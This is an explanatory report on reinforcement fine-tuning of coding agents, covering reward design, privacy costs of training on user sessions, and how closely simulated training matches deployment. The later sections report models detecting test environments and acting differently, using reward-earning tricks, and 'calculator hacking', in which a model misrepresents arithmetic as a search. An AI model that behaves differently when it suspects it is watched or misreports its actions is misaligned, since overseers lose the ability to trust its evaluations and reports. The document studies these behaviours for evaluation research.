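### Turning the F-score into a reward

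A bug detector needs high precision (the share of its reports that are real bugs) and high recall (the share of real bugs that it reports). The F-score combines them:

f_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

P and R are precision and recall, averaged over all tasks, and β = 1 weights them equally. Early versions trained with β = 1 flagged too many harmless changes, so Feng, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing SWE-Check*, switched to β = 0.5, which favours precision.

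Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each rollout, but averaging the rollouts' F-scores doesn't give the F-score that Cognition cares about, which is calculated from average precision and average recall. Suppose one rollout has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, and another has a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1. Their F-scores are 0.56 and 0.24, which average 0.40. But average precision and average recall are both 0.6, so the overall F-score is 0.6.

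A linear reward avoids this problem because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages. Feng and colleagues approximate the F-score near the model's initial precision P₀ and recall R₀:

f_β ≈ f_β(P₀, R₀) + x(P − P₀) + y(R − R₀)

The weights x and y are the slopes of the F-score at that point:

x = (1 + β²)R₀² / (β²P₀ + R₀)²

y = (1 + β²)β²P₀² / (β²P₀ + R₀)²

Dividing one by the other gives x/y = R₀² / (β²P₀²). Constants and overall scale don't affect which behaviour earns most, so only this ratio matters. The reward that Feng and colleagues used was

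reward = ½P + R

with P and R now measured on a single rollout. The ratio is therefore 1/2. With β = 0.5, this means 4(R₀/P₀)² = 1/2, so R₀/P₀ = √(1/8), or about 0.35. The companies don't publish the model's initial scores, but these weights imply that recall was about 35% of precision, for example 14% and 40%.

The reward gives recall twice the weight of precision, even though the F-score favours precision, because recall started so low. At 40% precision and 14% recall, one more point of recall raises the F-score by 0.87 points, compared with 0.43 for one more point of precision. If recall caught up with precision, the right weights would be four to one in favour of precision. Feng and colleagues kept the weights fixed because these gains per point didn't change much during training, and they suggest recalculating the weights if the model's precision and recall change further.

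The reward also determines how sure the model should be before reporting a bug. If a change has no bugs, reporting nothing earns the maximum of 1.5 and any report earns 0. When a change contains either one suspected bug or none, reporting the bug raises the expected reward only if it is more than 50% likely. Once the model has found one certain bug, reporting a second raises the expected reward at any likelihood above 33%, because a false alarm then lowers the reward by only 0.25. The reward therefore favors more caution on clean code than on code already known to be faulty.

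If a report merges two separate issues, the whole rollout scores 0. Without this rule, the model could probably have raised its score by bundling several guesses into one vague report.

### Learning to answer before the user leaves

Training had two phases, which differed only in the reward. The first and much longer phase rewarded finding bugs, however long it took. The second subtracted a penalty for slowness, which the companies estimated from the number of tokens and tool-calling turns.

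To set the penalty, they measured how soon Cognition's staff did something else after calling an early version. Of 538 recorded uses, 49% had another event within 5 seconds, 60% within 10, 81% within 30 and 95% within two minutes. The penalty follows this curve, rescaled to run from 0 for an instant answer to 1 for the slowest. Cutting response time from 30 seconds to 10 therefore lowers the penalty by about 0.3, compared with only about 0.1 for cutting it from two minutes to one.

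This is a rough measure of patience, because a quarter of the events came at 0 seconds, too early to be a reaction to waiting, and some later events may have come from people who already had their answer.

The second phase at first made the model faster with little loss of accuracy, by cutting unnecessary tokens and running more tool calls in parallel. Accuracy then began to fall noticeably, and the companies chose a stopping point based on how people used the product. When they tried training for accuracy and speed together from the start, the model tended to give quick, shallow analyses that missed real bugs. They don't publish figures for that comparison.

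### Familiar bugs and Cognition's own

On held-out tasks from the same dataset, training reduced the F1 gap between SWE-check and Opus 4.6 from 0.09 to 0. On bugs that Cognition had collected from its own codebase, the gap fell by about 40%, from 0.49 to 0.29. The second result matters more for a customer. After training, SWE-check still found bugs much less reliably than Opus 4.6 in the code of Cognition, which had commissioned it.

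The likely reason is that the training tasks came from public projects. The model may also have learned which kinds of bugs the dataset tends to record, which would help only on the first test. Feng and colleagues expect broader data and better base models to narrow the remaining gap.

SWE-check runs about ten times as fast as the frontier alternative, probably partly because it runs on specialised Cerebras chips and partly because the model is smaller. It now powers Windsurf's Quick Review feature. For a free check that programmers run many times a day, a fast but less accurate answer may well be more useful than one that arrives after they have moved on.

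### When a general model is the better choice

Most companies probably don't need a model of their own. Futurum's *Mistral Forge Takes Aim at RAG. But Who Actually Needs Custom Models?* argues that general models with good prompts or light fine-tuning are enough for customer service, the most popular use in the analyst firm's survey. Prompts are also much easier to update than a custom model when a policy changes.

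Training makes more sense when the model lacks knowledge that prompts can't easily supply, or when a good general model is too slow. C3 AI, a maker of business software, had both problems. Its internal programming system doesn't appear in public training data. In *What I learned from companies training their own models*, Lorica (2026) reports that models given relevant documents had a pass rate of only 11% on the company's coding test. Frontier models running as agents with tools reached around 60%, but took about two minutes per response. C3 AI trained its own model and uses it for work specific to its platform.

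The volume of work has to justify the cost. If a project costs $500,000 and the tuned model saves 2 cents per request, the customer breaks even after 25 million requests. If a better general model makes the tuned one obsolete after six months, the customer needs more than 4 million requests a month to break even in time.

Computing is often a small part of the cost. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax information, spent less than $450,000 on the final training run for its own model. Its chief technology officer puts the whole two-year effort at about $40 million, including staff and infrastructure. That project went far beyond reinforcement fine-tuning and included further pretraining on 200 billion tokens, so its cost is closer to an upper limit than a typical price. But a smaller project still needs experts to write the grader and engineers to keep the training environment working.

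Even with a reliable grader, reinforcement learning may add little. Microsoft's *When Does RL Actually Help Fine-Tuning?* reports that, in a controlled comparison, room for improvement after supervised training was not enough by itself for reinforcement learning to help. The model also has to succeed at least occasionally, which a customer can check cheaply by running it eight times on each task before training. If nearly every task produces eight failures or eight successes, the model has little to learn from.

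The tools also need to be fairly stable. A company about to replace its order system should wait, because the model would otherwise learn to use the old interface.

### Narrow models and new base models

Amazon advertises that reinforcement fine-tuning on Bedrock needs only "a small set of prompts". This makes training cheap, but the model sees the same tasks repeatedly and may learn the quirks of those tasks and of the grader. Tests drawn from the training dataset can also overstate a model's performance. If Cognition had tested SWE-check only on held-out tasks from that model's training dataset, it would have wrongly concluded that the model matched Opus 4.6.

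The same caution applies to an example in VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Forge to help companies build proprietary AI models*. Mistral said it helped a hedge fund write its own benchmarks, then trained a model to do well on them. Good scores on those benchmarks are weak evidence of how well the model would do other work, unless the fund kept some tasks out of training.

Specialisation can also damage other abilities. Thomson Reuters first tried LoRA, which saves computing resources by training small matrices that are added to the unchanged original weights. Lorica reports, without giving figures, that the company's models got better at the chosen tasks and worse at others. Evidence from agent training is mixed. The model that Mehta and colleagues trained on a single imitation company improved on several outside benchmarks, but in early experiments for *Paying Less Generalization Tax*,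 training lowered scores in unfamiliar environments. A customer therefore has to test its own model on the general skills it wants to keep.

Self-distillation fine-tuning may help. It uses expert demonstrations to guide a model's learning from its own responses, instead of having it copy the experts' text. Thinking Machines reports that it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's tool-use accuracy from 42.9% to 70.6%, compared with 63.2% for ordinary imitation. These figures show better learning of the new skill but don't measure what the model forgot.

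Some loss of general ability is acceptable if the tuned model handles only its own task. SWE-check, for example, doesn't need to be able to write emails. Thomson Reuters sends only 5 to 10% of the model requests in its legal assistant to its own model, mostly for reviewing large collections of documents, and uses other companies' models for much of the rest. Microsoft's *From fine-tuning to shared serving* describes a way to run several tuned LoRA add-ons on the same hardware, so a company could have a tuned model for each task without paying for separate machines.

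Tuned weights don't transfer from one base model to the next, so a customer has to repeat the training each time it adopts a newer one. C3 AI has done this on five generations of open models. The customer can reuse the tasks, the environment and the grader as long as it controls them. It can also use them to test a new general model before training anything. If that model already beats the tuned one at an acceptable speed and price, the customer can stop maintaining its own.

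## What training on user data costs in privacy

A model tuned for one customer learns only from that customer's data. But products like Cursor and Copilot give everyone the same weights, so something the model memorises from one user's session could turn up in another's. Users' data can also leak before training.

### Secrets, staff and masked names

In July 2026, a security researcher reported that Grok Build, a coding agent from SpaceX's AI division, SpaceXAI, was uploading entire code repositories to the company's cloud storage. In one test, the agent sent 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, quotes a user who ran the agent in their home directory and saw it upload their SSH keys and password manager database.

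The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* criticises the company behind Grok for taking the code's version history and .env files, where programmers keep passwords and access tokens. The version history may still contain passwords that someone deleted years ago.

SpaceXAI stopped retaining data by default on 12 July, and Elon Musk promised to delete everything already uploaded, though it was unclear how users could check this. Deletion also doesn't undo the exposure, so anyone whose repository contained a key still has to replace it.

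Staff may also see users' private data, because somebody who investigates a bad session may have to read it. Cursor's *Privacy Policy* bars staff from reading the Gmail and Drive data that users connect to its assistant, Grok Bot, except for support requests, security investigations and legal demands.

A trace can still identify someone after names and email addresses are masked, because the remaining details can be combined. Suppose a masked session shows a library that one developer in 10,000 uses, along with a time zone and working pattern that together fit one in 1,000. If the library is independent of the other two details, about 3 of 30 million developers match all three. Code is especially revealing because file names and comments often describe the company's business.

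### What a model remembers

Memorisation is the privacy risk specific to training. In 2021, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that an outsider could recover some of GPT-2's training text. They generated a large amount of text with the model, picked out passages to which it assigned unusually high probability, and confirmed that more than 600 were memorised. These included names, phone numbers and code. Some of the passages had appeared in only one training document.

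That experiment concerned pretraining, in which a model learns to predict every word of its data. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) provides the best comparison with reinforcement learning. Models were much less likely to memorise examples used for the reward model or for reinforcement learning than examples used directly for fine-tuning. But after reinforcement learning, models still retained most of what they had memorised during an earlier fine-tuning stage. Learning directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model, led to more copying of training data than reinforcement learning.

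Training methods that reduce memorisation still leave some. Barbero, Gu and colleagues reported in *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) that open models readily reproduced data from later training stages, including reinforcement learning. They looked for passages with the same meaning as well as the same wording, and found at least ten times as much reproduced data as text matching alone would have shown. The data came from research datasets, not private coding sessions, but the result is a good reason not to assume that prompts used in reinforcement learning stay hidden.

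### Why a reward copies less than text

A reward that is either 1 or 0 carries very little information. If success has probability p, the reward carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is at most 1 bit, when p is 50%, and about 0.47 bits when p is 90%. An access key made of 40 random hexadecimal characters contains 160 bits. A learner that saw only the rewards would therefore need at least 160 sessions to work out the key, even if every reward depended on it. A model that learns to predict the text of the session trains on all 40 characters at once.

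The policy gradient also depends on the tokens the model wrote. If the agent copied the 40-character key into a configuration file and the user was happy, the update makes the model more likely to write that key again.

The push is usually small. For each token, it is proportional to 1 − p, where p is now the probability the model gave that token. An agent copying a key from its prompt might give each character a probability of 99%, so 1 − p is 0.01. A model learning to predict the same key without having seen it gives each character a probability of about 1/16, so 1 − p is about 0.94. Training on the copied key also mainly teaches the model to write the key when it is in the prompt, but an attacker needs the model to write it when it isn't. However, training may repeat a prompt many times, and the small pushes can add up.

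Loss masks help because they stop the model from training directly on users' messages and tool results. Training on hints is riskier than training on a reward alone, because the detail that makes a hint more useful as feedback can include private information. If a user's correction contains a client's name, a teacher model with that correction in its context will give the name a high probability, and the student learns to do the same.

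### What the companies allow

Most coding tools let their makers train on individuals' sessions but exclude business customers by default. GitHub adopted this arrangement on 24 April 2026 (*Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, 2026). Anthropic required existing users to choose whether to allow training by 8 October 2025 (*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes this as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the new policy permits training unless the user turns it off.

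The table also draws on OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Data usage* and Cursor's *Privacy and data*.

| Company | Individual accounts | How to stop it | Retention | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Trains on Copilot sessions by default | A setting, which stops collection from then on | No single period in the 2026 terms | Excluded |
| Anthropic | Trains if the setting is on, including on Claude Code sessions | The same setting | Up to 5 years if on, 30 days if off | Excluded unless the customer opts in |
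| OpenAI | Trains on ChatGPT and Codex sessions by default | A setting or the privacy portal, for new conversations | No fixed period for training data | Excluded unless the customer opts in |
| Cursor | Trains if Privacy Mode is off | Privacy Mode | As long as Cursor needs the data | Privacy Mode on by default |

If someone opts out of training at OpenAI but later gives an answer a thumbs up, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. Codex has a separate control for training on full environments, which the ordinary ChatGPT setting doesn't change.

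GitHub excludes the stored copies of private repositories (code "at rest") from its training data. But it says that when someone uses Copilot in a private repository, the prompts and pieces of code Copilot handles can be included. GitHub may share this data with Microsoft but not with outside model providers. An undated Microsoft page gives retention periods of 28 days for some Copilot prompts and two years for records of how people use Copilot. Those rules probably predate the April change, since the page also lists prompts from chat and completions in the editor as not retained.

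According to its page *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic keeps flagged conversations for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven. Business customers can have a "zero data retention" agreement, but Axios reports that Anthropic began keeping data from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days for safety work, despite having such agreements with several customers.

Augment's promise covers customers' proprietary code in general. Dong adds that an outside auditor verified the company's practices. Applied Compute's narrower assurance about Windsurf customers' code covers only SWE-check, not Cognition's other models.

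### Cursor's terms and Grok 4.5

Cursor changed its terms twice in the weeks around its sale to SpaceX. Before June 2026, it promised Privacy Mode users that neither Cursor nor third parties would ever train on their code, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which archives companies' terms. The June version kept the ban on training but added that model providers could store conversations that triggered their abuse detectors.

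With Privacy Mode off, Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* allowed the company to train on code, prompts and editor actions. It also allowed Cursor to send prompts and limited telemetry to the provider of the model the user chose, except for accounts created before 15 October 2025. According to ConductAtlas, on 15 July Cursor removed the sentence about this sharing and the exemption, and added SpaceXAI to the providers whose retention rules users should read. Cursor may have stopped the sharing, or only stopped describing it. The rule allowing training was unchanged in the version of 3 September, after the purchase.

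Cursor's privacy policy lets it share personal data with any company that controls it, which since the purchase means SpaceX. SpaceX must use the data consistently with the same policy, which permits training only on material that users agreed to share or reported as feedback, or that was flagged for security review.

Cursor says that Grok 4.5, which it released with SpaceXAI in July, was trained on "trillions of tokens of Cursor data". In June, SpaceX said that the two companies had been training a model together for several months, according to Fortune (2026). In a post collected by Backlist, Musk also said that "a lot of Cursor data" had gone into the supplementary training of a Grok base model.

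These statements don't specify which users the data came from. Judging by Cursor's terms, it should have come from people with Privacy Mode off, which would exclude most business users. In the forum thread *Share your Thoughts on Grok 4.5!*, Cursor confirmed that Privacy Mode protects people who use Grok 4.5, but didn't say whose sessions trained it. In *Four months before the deal closed, the data was already moving*, Onyx Digital asks both companies whether the data included paid enterprise accounts and whether users could opt out. The companies' announcements don't answer either question.

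The joint training may also conflict with an earlier promise. In an undated entry in Slack's app directory, Cursor says it may use data from people without Privacy Mode to improve its own product "but never for third-party training". SpaceXAI was still a separate company when the joint training began. Cursor might consider a jointly trained model its own, but it hasn't explained how the promise applied.

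Cursor disclosed that an old snapshot of its own codebase accidentally entered Grok 4.5's training data and gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor has removed the snapshot from the data for future models, but Grok 4.5 has already learned from it. A customer's code could enter training data through a similar mistake.

### Safeguards and what they cost

The easiest safeguard is not to record secrets at all. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex makes configured secrets available during environment setup and removes them before the agent starts work. This prevents the agent from leaking those secrets, but also from doing tasks that need them.

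Scanning removes secrets after they have entered a session, and it always misses some. If 2% of a million sessions contain a secret and a scanner catches 95% of those, a thousand sessions still contain one. If the scanner also raises a false alarm on 1% of the clean sessions, it alters 9,800 of them unnecessarily. Scanning for known patterns also leaves everything else in place. When Claude Code users volunteer their transcripts after a survey, for example, the software removes recognisable keys before upload but leaves source code and file contents as they are. Anthropic doesn't train on these transcripts.

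Masking has to replace a name with the same substitute everywhere, or the task may break. But consistent substitutes link a person's sessions, which makes re-identification easier.

To protect privacy, a developer can have a model rewrite a user's session as a new task with a different company, codebase and data. The new task can preserve the kind of bug and the user's habits without any of the original text. But the model may copy a distinctive detail, and it tends to remove the unusual conditions that made the real session useful. Training inside the customer's own systems keeps the original data intact and private, but it requires a separate model that can't learn from other customers' sessions.

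Differentially private training gives the strongest guarantee. In its usual form, the trainer limits the influence of each person's data on an update and then adds noise:

g = (1/B) · [ Σᵢ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise ]

Here gᵢ is the gradient from user i's data, B is the number of users in the batch, and C is the most any one user can contribute. The noise has a standard deviation of σC in any single direction, and the developer chooses σ. With σ = 1, a habit that 1,000 users share can be clearly detectable even though one user's project name is too faint to distinguish from the noise. But because the noise affects every weight, its total length in a model with a billion weights is about 32,000 times C, so the batches have to be very large.

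The measured loss in performance depends on how much the model has to learn privately. In 2021, Yu, Naik and colleagues reported in *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* that private fine-tuning with ε = 6.7 lowered accuracy on a language-understanding test from 90.2% to 87.8%. The loss is small, but the privacy guarantee is weak, since e^6.7 is about 800. In 2025, Google trained all of its small model VaultGemma privately, with ε = 2, and it performed about as well as non-private models from five years earlier. Neither result concerns agents, and the noise added for privacy probably harms their training more because their sessions are long and their successes are rare.

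Frequent updates weaken privacy further because the privacy loss accumulates. A model that Cursor updated every five hours would get about 1,750 updates a year. If each update had ε = 0.1 and used the same person's data, the total ε would be 175 by simple addition, or about 40 by a tighter formula with δ at one in a million. Both totals are too large to guarantee much privacy. Using each person's data in at most ten updates would keep the total at 1 or less, but it would discard most of what the heaviest users contribute.

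### Deletion and the law

Deleting a conversation doesn't remove what a model learned from it. Anthropic says that deleting a conversation or opting out keeps the data out of future training, but doesn't affect models already trained or training runs in progress. Retraining without the data is the only sure way to remove its influence, and no company will retrain a frontier model for each request.

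The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for reusing personal data for training. GitHub relies on "legitimate interest" for EU and UK users, so it doesn't have to ask for their consent. Users can object under Article 21, and the company must then erase their data under Article 17 unless it has overriding grounds to keep it. Users have a harder time exercising these rights when they can't see what a company holds. Data Leverage's *The Coding Agent Data Deal* notes that Anthropic has no web page where people can view their stored Claude Code transcripts, and that the same seems true of Codex.

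The law also helps explain the exemptions for business accounts. Under Article 28, a company that processes personal data for a customer may act only on the customer's instructions. Cursor has this role when an employer provides the account, so it can't decide on its own to train on the personal data. For individual users in Europe, Cognition's *Privacy policy* names Cognition as the controller, the party that decides how the data is used and is responsible for it.

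The right to erasure may apply to a model's weights, depending partly on whether the model has memorised personal data. Under the European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely to reveal personal data when someone queries it. If a company trained on data unlawfully, a regulator can order it to delete the data and, in some cases, the model.

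In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required the photo app Everalbum to delete models it had developed with users' pictures. In 2024 the FTC warned that quietly changing a privacy policy to allow AI training could be unfair or deceptive, especially for data people had provided under the old terms. GitHub announced its policy change a month in advance, and Anthropic applied its own only to new or resumed chats.

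### The users who are missing

Opting out protects people but makes the training data less representative. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* (2026), for example, bars personal Copilot plans from the university's code unless the user disables training and gets written approval. Banks, hospitals and government agencies are likely to be at least as strict. The remaining sessions will include many personal projects and few old internal systems, although the companies that own those systems may be the model's most valuable customers.

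Giving the rare business sessions more weight corrects this only partly. Suppose businesses account for 60,000 of 100,000 sessions and 2% of those are available for training, compared with half of the 40,000 from individuals. The training data then has 1,200 business sessions and 20,000 individual ones, so each business session has to count 25 times as much as an individual one to restore the original balance. An average estimated from these 21,200 weighted sessions is only as precise as one from about 3,200 randomly sampled sessions. Weighting also assumes that businesses that share their data resemble those that refuse, which is doubtful, and it can't help if no business shares any.

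Companies can also train on their own employees' sessions instead of customers'. GitHub says that data from Microsoft staff raised acceptance rates in several programming languages, though it gives no figures. Microsoft's programmers work on large private codebases, so their sessions may be closer to those of business customers than sessions on hobby projects are, but these programmers share one company's tools and habits.

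The privacy settings people are offered also affect whose data is used for training. A writer for the privacy service DeleteMe accidentally allowed training when signing up for Cursor, while a user in Cursor's forum deliberately turned Privacy Mode off to help improve Composer and Grok. Another user wanted to share personal projects but keep work private, and asked for a separate setting for each repository. Such a setting would give Cursor more data with clearer consent, though most of it would be similar to the data Cursor already has.

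## Measuring how closely training matches deployment

Privacy rules leave developers with an unrepresentative sample of real use, so they need to check how closely the training environments they build from it match deployment. They can compare training tasks with real requests, test whether a model can tell simulated sessions from real ones, and see whether models that improve in training also do better with users. The last check is the most convincing, but it is also the most expensive.

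### Comparing the tasks

The simplest comparison uses the mix of task types. If pᵢ is type i's share of the training tasks and qᵢ is its share of real sessions, the mismatch is

D = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

D is the fraction of training tasks that would have to change type to match real use. A training set that matched Claude Code usage in October 2025 would have had 33% debugging, 14% operations, 10% writing and data analysis, and 43% other work. By April 2026, real use had shifted to about 19% debugging, 21% operations, 20% writing and data analysis, and 40% other work, so D for that training set would have risen from 0 to 17%.

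Tasks of the same type can still differ in size and in how much the user explains, and CursorBench differs from public benchmarks in both. Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that Cursor traces committed code back to the request that produced it, which gives a real prompt paired with a real solution. Many of the tasks come from sessions of Cursor's own engineers. They require a median change of 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in public benchmarks. Their prompts are shorter, however. According to Cursor, the median is 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes one CursorBench prompt that consists of an error trace and the word "fix", and another in which the user blames the wrong part of the program, to test whether the model challenges the user.

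However, Cursor's engineers build coding agents for a living and know what to expect from one, so a student or a bank's programmer may ask for different things in different words. Tracing tasks from committed code also misses sessions that produced nothing worth committing. The published figures describe the tasks Cursor tests on, so they are only indirect evidence about the tasks it trains on.

### Whether a model can tell the difference

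Training and production tasks can match on every measure a developer thought of and still differ in a way that a model can detect. Cassano says models sometimes detect that an environment is fake, and they may then behave differently in it. Cassano's example in the Sequoia Capital interview is a model trying tricks that have earned it a higher reward in the fake environment. Those tricks may be useless in production, in which case the training score would overstate how good the model is. Cassano didn't say how often this happens.

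OpenAI has measured directly whether models recognize tests. In December 2025 it published a post on evaluations built from production conversations, and in June 2026 Williams, Sheahan and colleagues followed with *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They cut off real ChatGPT conversations after a user message and had a new model write the next response. To test realism, they gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or a test. They also counted how often the model that wrote a transcript had reasoned about how someone would check its work.

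| Source of the transcript | Labelled as a test | Reasoned about being checked |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Real conversations with a new last response | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 29% |
| OpenAI's private coding test | 99.5% | 17% |
| Tests designed to reveal reward hacking | 100% | 76% |

GPT-5.2 relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The few real conversations it mislabelled often came from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. The close match in the first two rows is less impressive than it looks, because those transcripts are real except for the last response.

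Agent sessions are harder to simulate because each tool result depends on files and services outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues tested such simulations on about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI staff using Codex. A language model wrote the tool results, and a judging model had to pick the real final turn over the simulated one. At first it picked the simulated version only 11.6% of the time. That share rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could consult the original session, run commands in a copy of the codebase from that time, look up similar tool calls and read from live services.

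That result shows that a convincing simulation is possible, but the original session helps less when the new model takes a different path, and training is designed to produce such paths. The researchers also improved the simulator over eight rounds against the same kind of judge. They strengthened the judge too, but a different one might still find clues that a session is simulated.

Simulations with less real material are much easier to recognise. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studied safety tests in which one model invents the whole situation for another. Four tested models compared pairs of transcripts, one simulated and one from real use, and chose the simulated one as more realistic in only 1–14% of pairs. The range rose to 6–26% when the simulator wrote several versions of each message and a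 copy of the tested model criticised them and picked the most convincing.

Running the model in its real harness also helped, but the gain varied by model. On coding tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from choosing the simulated transcript 9% of the time to 21%, while Claude Opus 4.8 went only from 2% to 3%. Some of the remaining gap came from the tests' far-fetched situations, so Ahlqvist and colleagues also started simulations from the first messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions. Even with the same task, both models chose the simulation less than 20% of the time when either technique was used alone. A production harness and a real request are therefore not enough to make a session look real.

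Stronger models also seem to be better at telling simulated transcripts from real ones. In a separate experiment with the unimproved tests, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the simulated transcript as the real one 66% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 12% and Opus 4.7 3%. A newer model may therefore recognize a simulated environment that its predecessor couldn't distinguish from real use.

Continuing a real session may be the best way to avoid this. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts from 100 real coding sessions in SWE-chat and simulates what happens next. The continued sessions scored 5.5 points lower for realism than the originals in one comparison and about the same in the others. With only ten sessions per comparison, the study could have missed differences of several points.

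A model's ability to recognise a simulation is an imperfect measure of whether training is realistic enough. The model might spot a simulation from an odd file name that has no effect on its work, or fail to notice that a simulated billing system never issues refunds. Comparing the same model's behaviour in simulation and in deployment is more informative. When Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4's Codex sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were close to those in the real sessions.

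### What an A/B test costs

An A/B test assigns users at random, so any difference between the groups that is too large to be chance comes from the change of model. But the improvements are hard to distinguish from chance because they are small and users' reactions vary a lot.

Suppose that 10% of sessions lead to a dissatisfied follow-up and a new model lowers this by 3.13%, the relative fall reported for Composer 1.5. The rate drops from 10% to 9.687%, a difference Δ of 0.00313. At the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (the test's power), the number of sessions needed in each group is about

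n ≈ 16 · p(1 − p) / Δ² = 16 × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.00313² ≈ 147,000

The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded. The 1.96 comes from the significance level, the 0.84 comes from the power, and the 2 is there because both groups' rates are uncertain. The earlier estimate of 31,000 sessions was lower because it assumed a 20% rate and only about an even chance of detecting the fall.

Halving the improvement quadruples the number of sessions required. The formula also holds only if sessions are independent, but some people complain much more than others. If each user contributes m sessions with a correlation of ρ between them, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten sessions per user and a correlation of 0.1, each group needs about 280,000 sessions from 28,000 users.

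Large products can run A/B tests on their best candidate models but not on every checkpoint. GitHub trains dozens of candidates a month for its edit suggestions, and uses offline tests and staff trials to choose which ones to A/B test. In the summer of 2025 it tested nearly thirty candidates and found none good enough to replace the existing model.

Testing many candidates also produces false winners. If 30 models are no better than the current one and each gets its own A/B test, there is a 53% chance that at least one will look significantly better (1 − 0.975³⁰). The developer therefore needs a stricter threshold or a second test of the winner. Some customers also have to use the losing models during the tests.

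### Simulated scores and live results

Offline tests are useful if they predict which models would win an A/B test. Cursor has published results for one change that it measured both offline and in live use. *Improving agent with semantic search* (Heule, Jia and Jain) reports that giving agents semantic search raised their accuracy on questions about codebases by an average of 12.5%. In live use, it raised the amount of agent-written code that users kept by only 0.3%, or by 2.6% in codebases with at least 1,000 files. Users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 2.2% more often when agents lacked semantic search.

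The offline test correctly predicted that the tool would help, but poorly predicted how much. Heule and colleagues explain that the A/B test covered all requests, many of which don't require a search. If a tool helps with only one request in ten, the average gain across all live requests is a tenth of the gain on the requests it helps.

For whole models, Jain reports that CursorBench rankings follow Cursor's live measures more closely than public benchmarks do, but the post's text gives no correlation coefficient. Outsiders can't easily check this, and the CursorBench scores published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, come from Cursor's own leaderboard. Jain adds that live tests catch some regressions that offline graders miss because the output looks correct, even though developers find it less useful.

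Kim and colleagues found a rank correlation with Agent Arena's ranking of 0.53 for a benchmark with no user, compared with 0.80 for SWE-WhatIf and 0.60 for SWE-Together. We would expect this order if simulated users add realism, but a random ranking of five models reaches 0.80 about 4% of the time and 0.60 about 12%.

Williams and colleagues compared many more simulated and live results, but they studied misbehaviour rather than skill. They used simulated conversations to forecast how often three new models would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tools. The forecasts and the rates after release had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

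The correlation is high partly because some behaviours are far more common than others. GPT-5.4 invented facts in 322 of every 100,000 responses and showed signs of suspecting a test in about 2, so even a crude forecast would rank many of the behaviours correctly. Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like the previous model. But where a behaviour's frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation beat that assumption in 8 of 11 cases.

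A developer who compares training scores with live results faces the same problem. A strong correlation across many models may only show that the best models are better at everything. It is weak evidence that a two-point gain between checkpoints will also appear in live results.

The simulation's worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulation software and the product rather than from the choice of conversations. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

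### How a realistic environment can rank models wrongly

An environment can overstate every model's ability and still rank the models correctly. With the gap G(π) defined earlier as simulated performance minus real performance, the simulated lead of model A over model B is

ψₛ(A) − ψₛ(B) = [ψᵣ(A) − ψᵣ(B)] + [G(A) − G(B)]

If a simulation shifts both models' scores by the same 20 points, the difference between them stays the same. But if it raises model A's score by 5 points and leaves model B's unchanged, A will score higher even when it is really 4 points worse.

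This can happen even if every task is an exact copy of a real one. Suppose A solves 80% of clear requests and 40% of vague ones, while B solves 70% and 60%.

| Share of clear requests | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, in training | 72% | 68% |
| 50%, in real use | 60% | 65% |

A wins whenever more than two-thirds of the requests are clear. Kim and colleagues found a similar reversal in their replays. GPT-6 Sol came first of five models on tasks where the user's requests didn't depend on what happened during the session, and fourth on tasks where some did. The two groups had only 35 and 23 tasks, so the exact ranks are uncertain, but a test with no reactive users would have favoured GPT-6 Sol.

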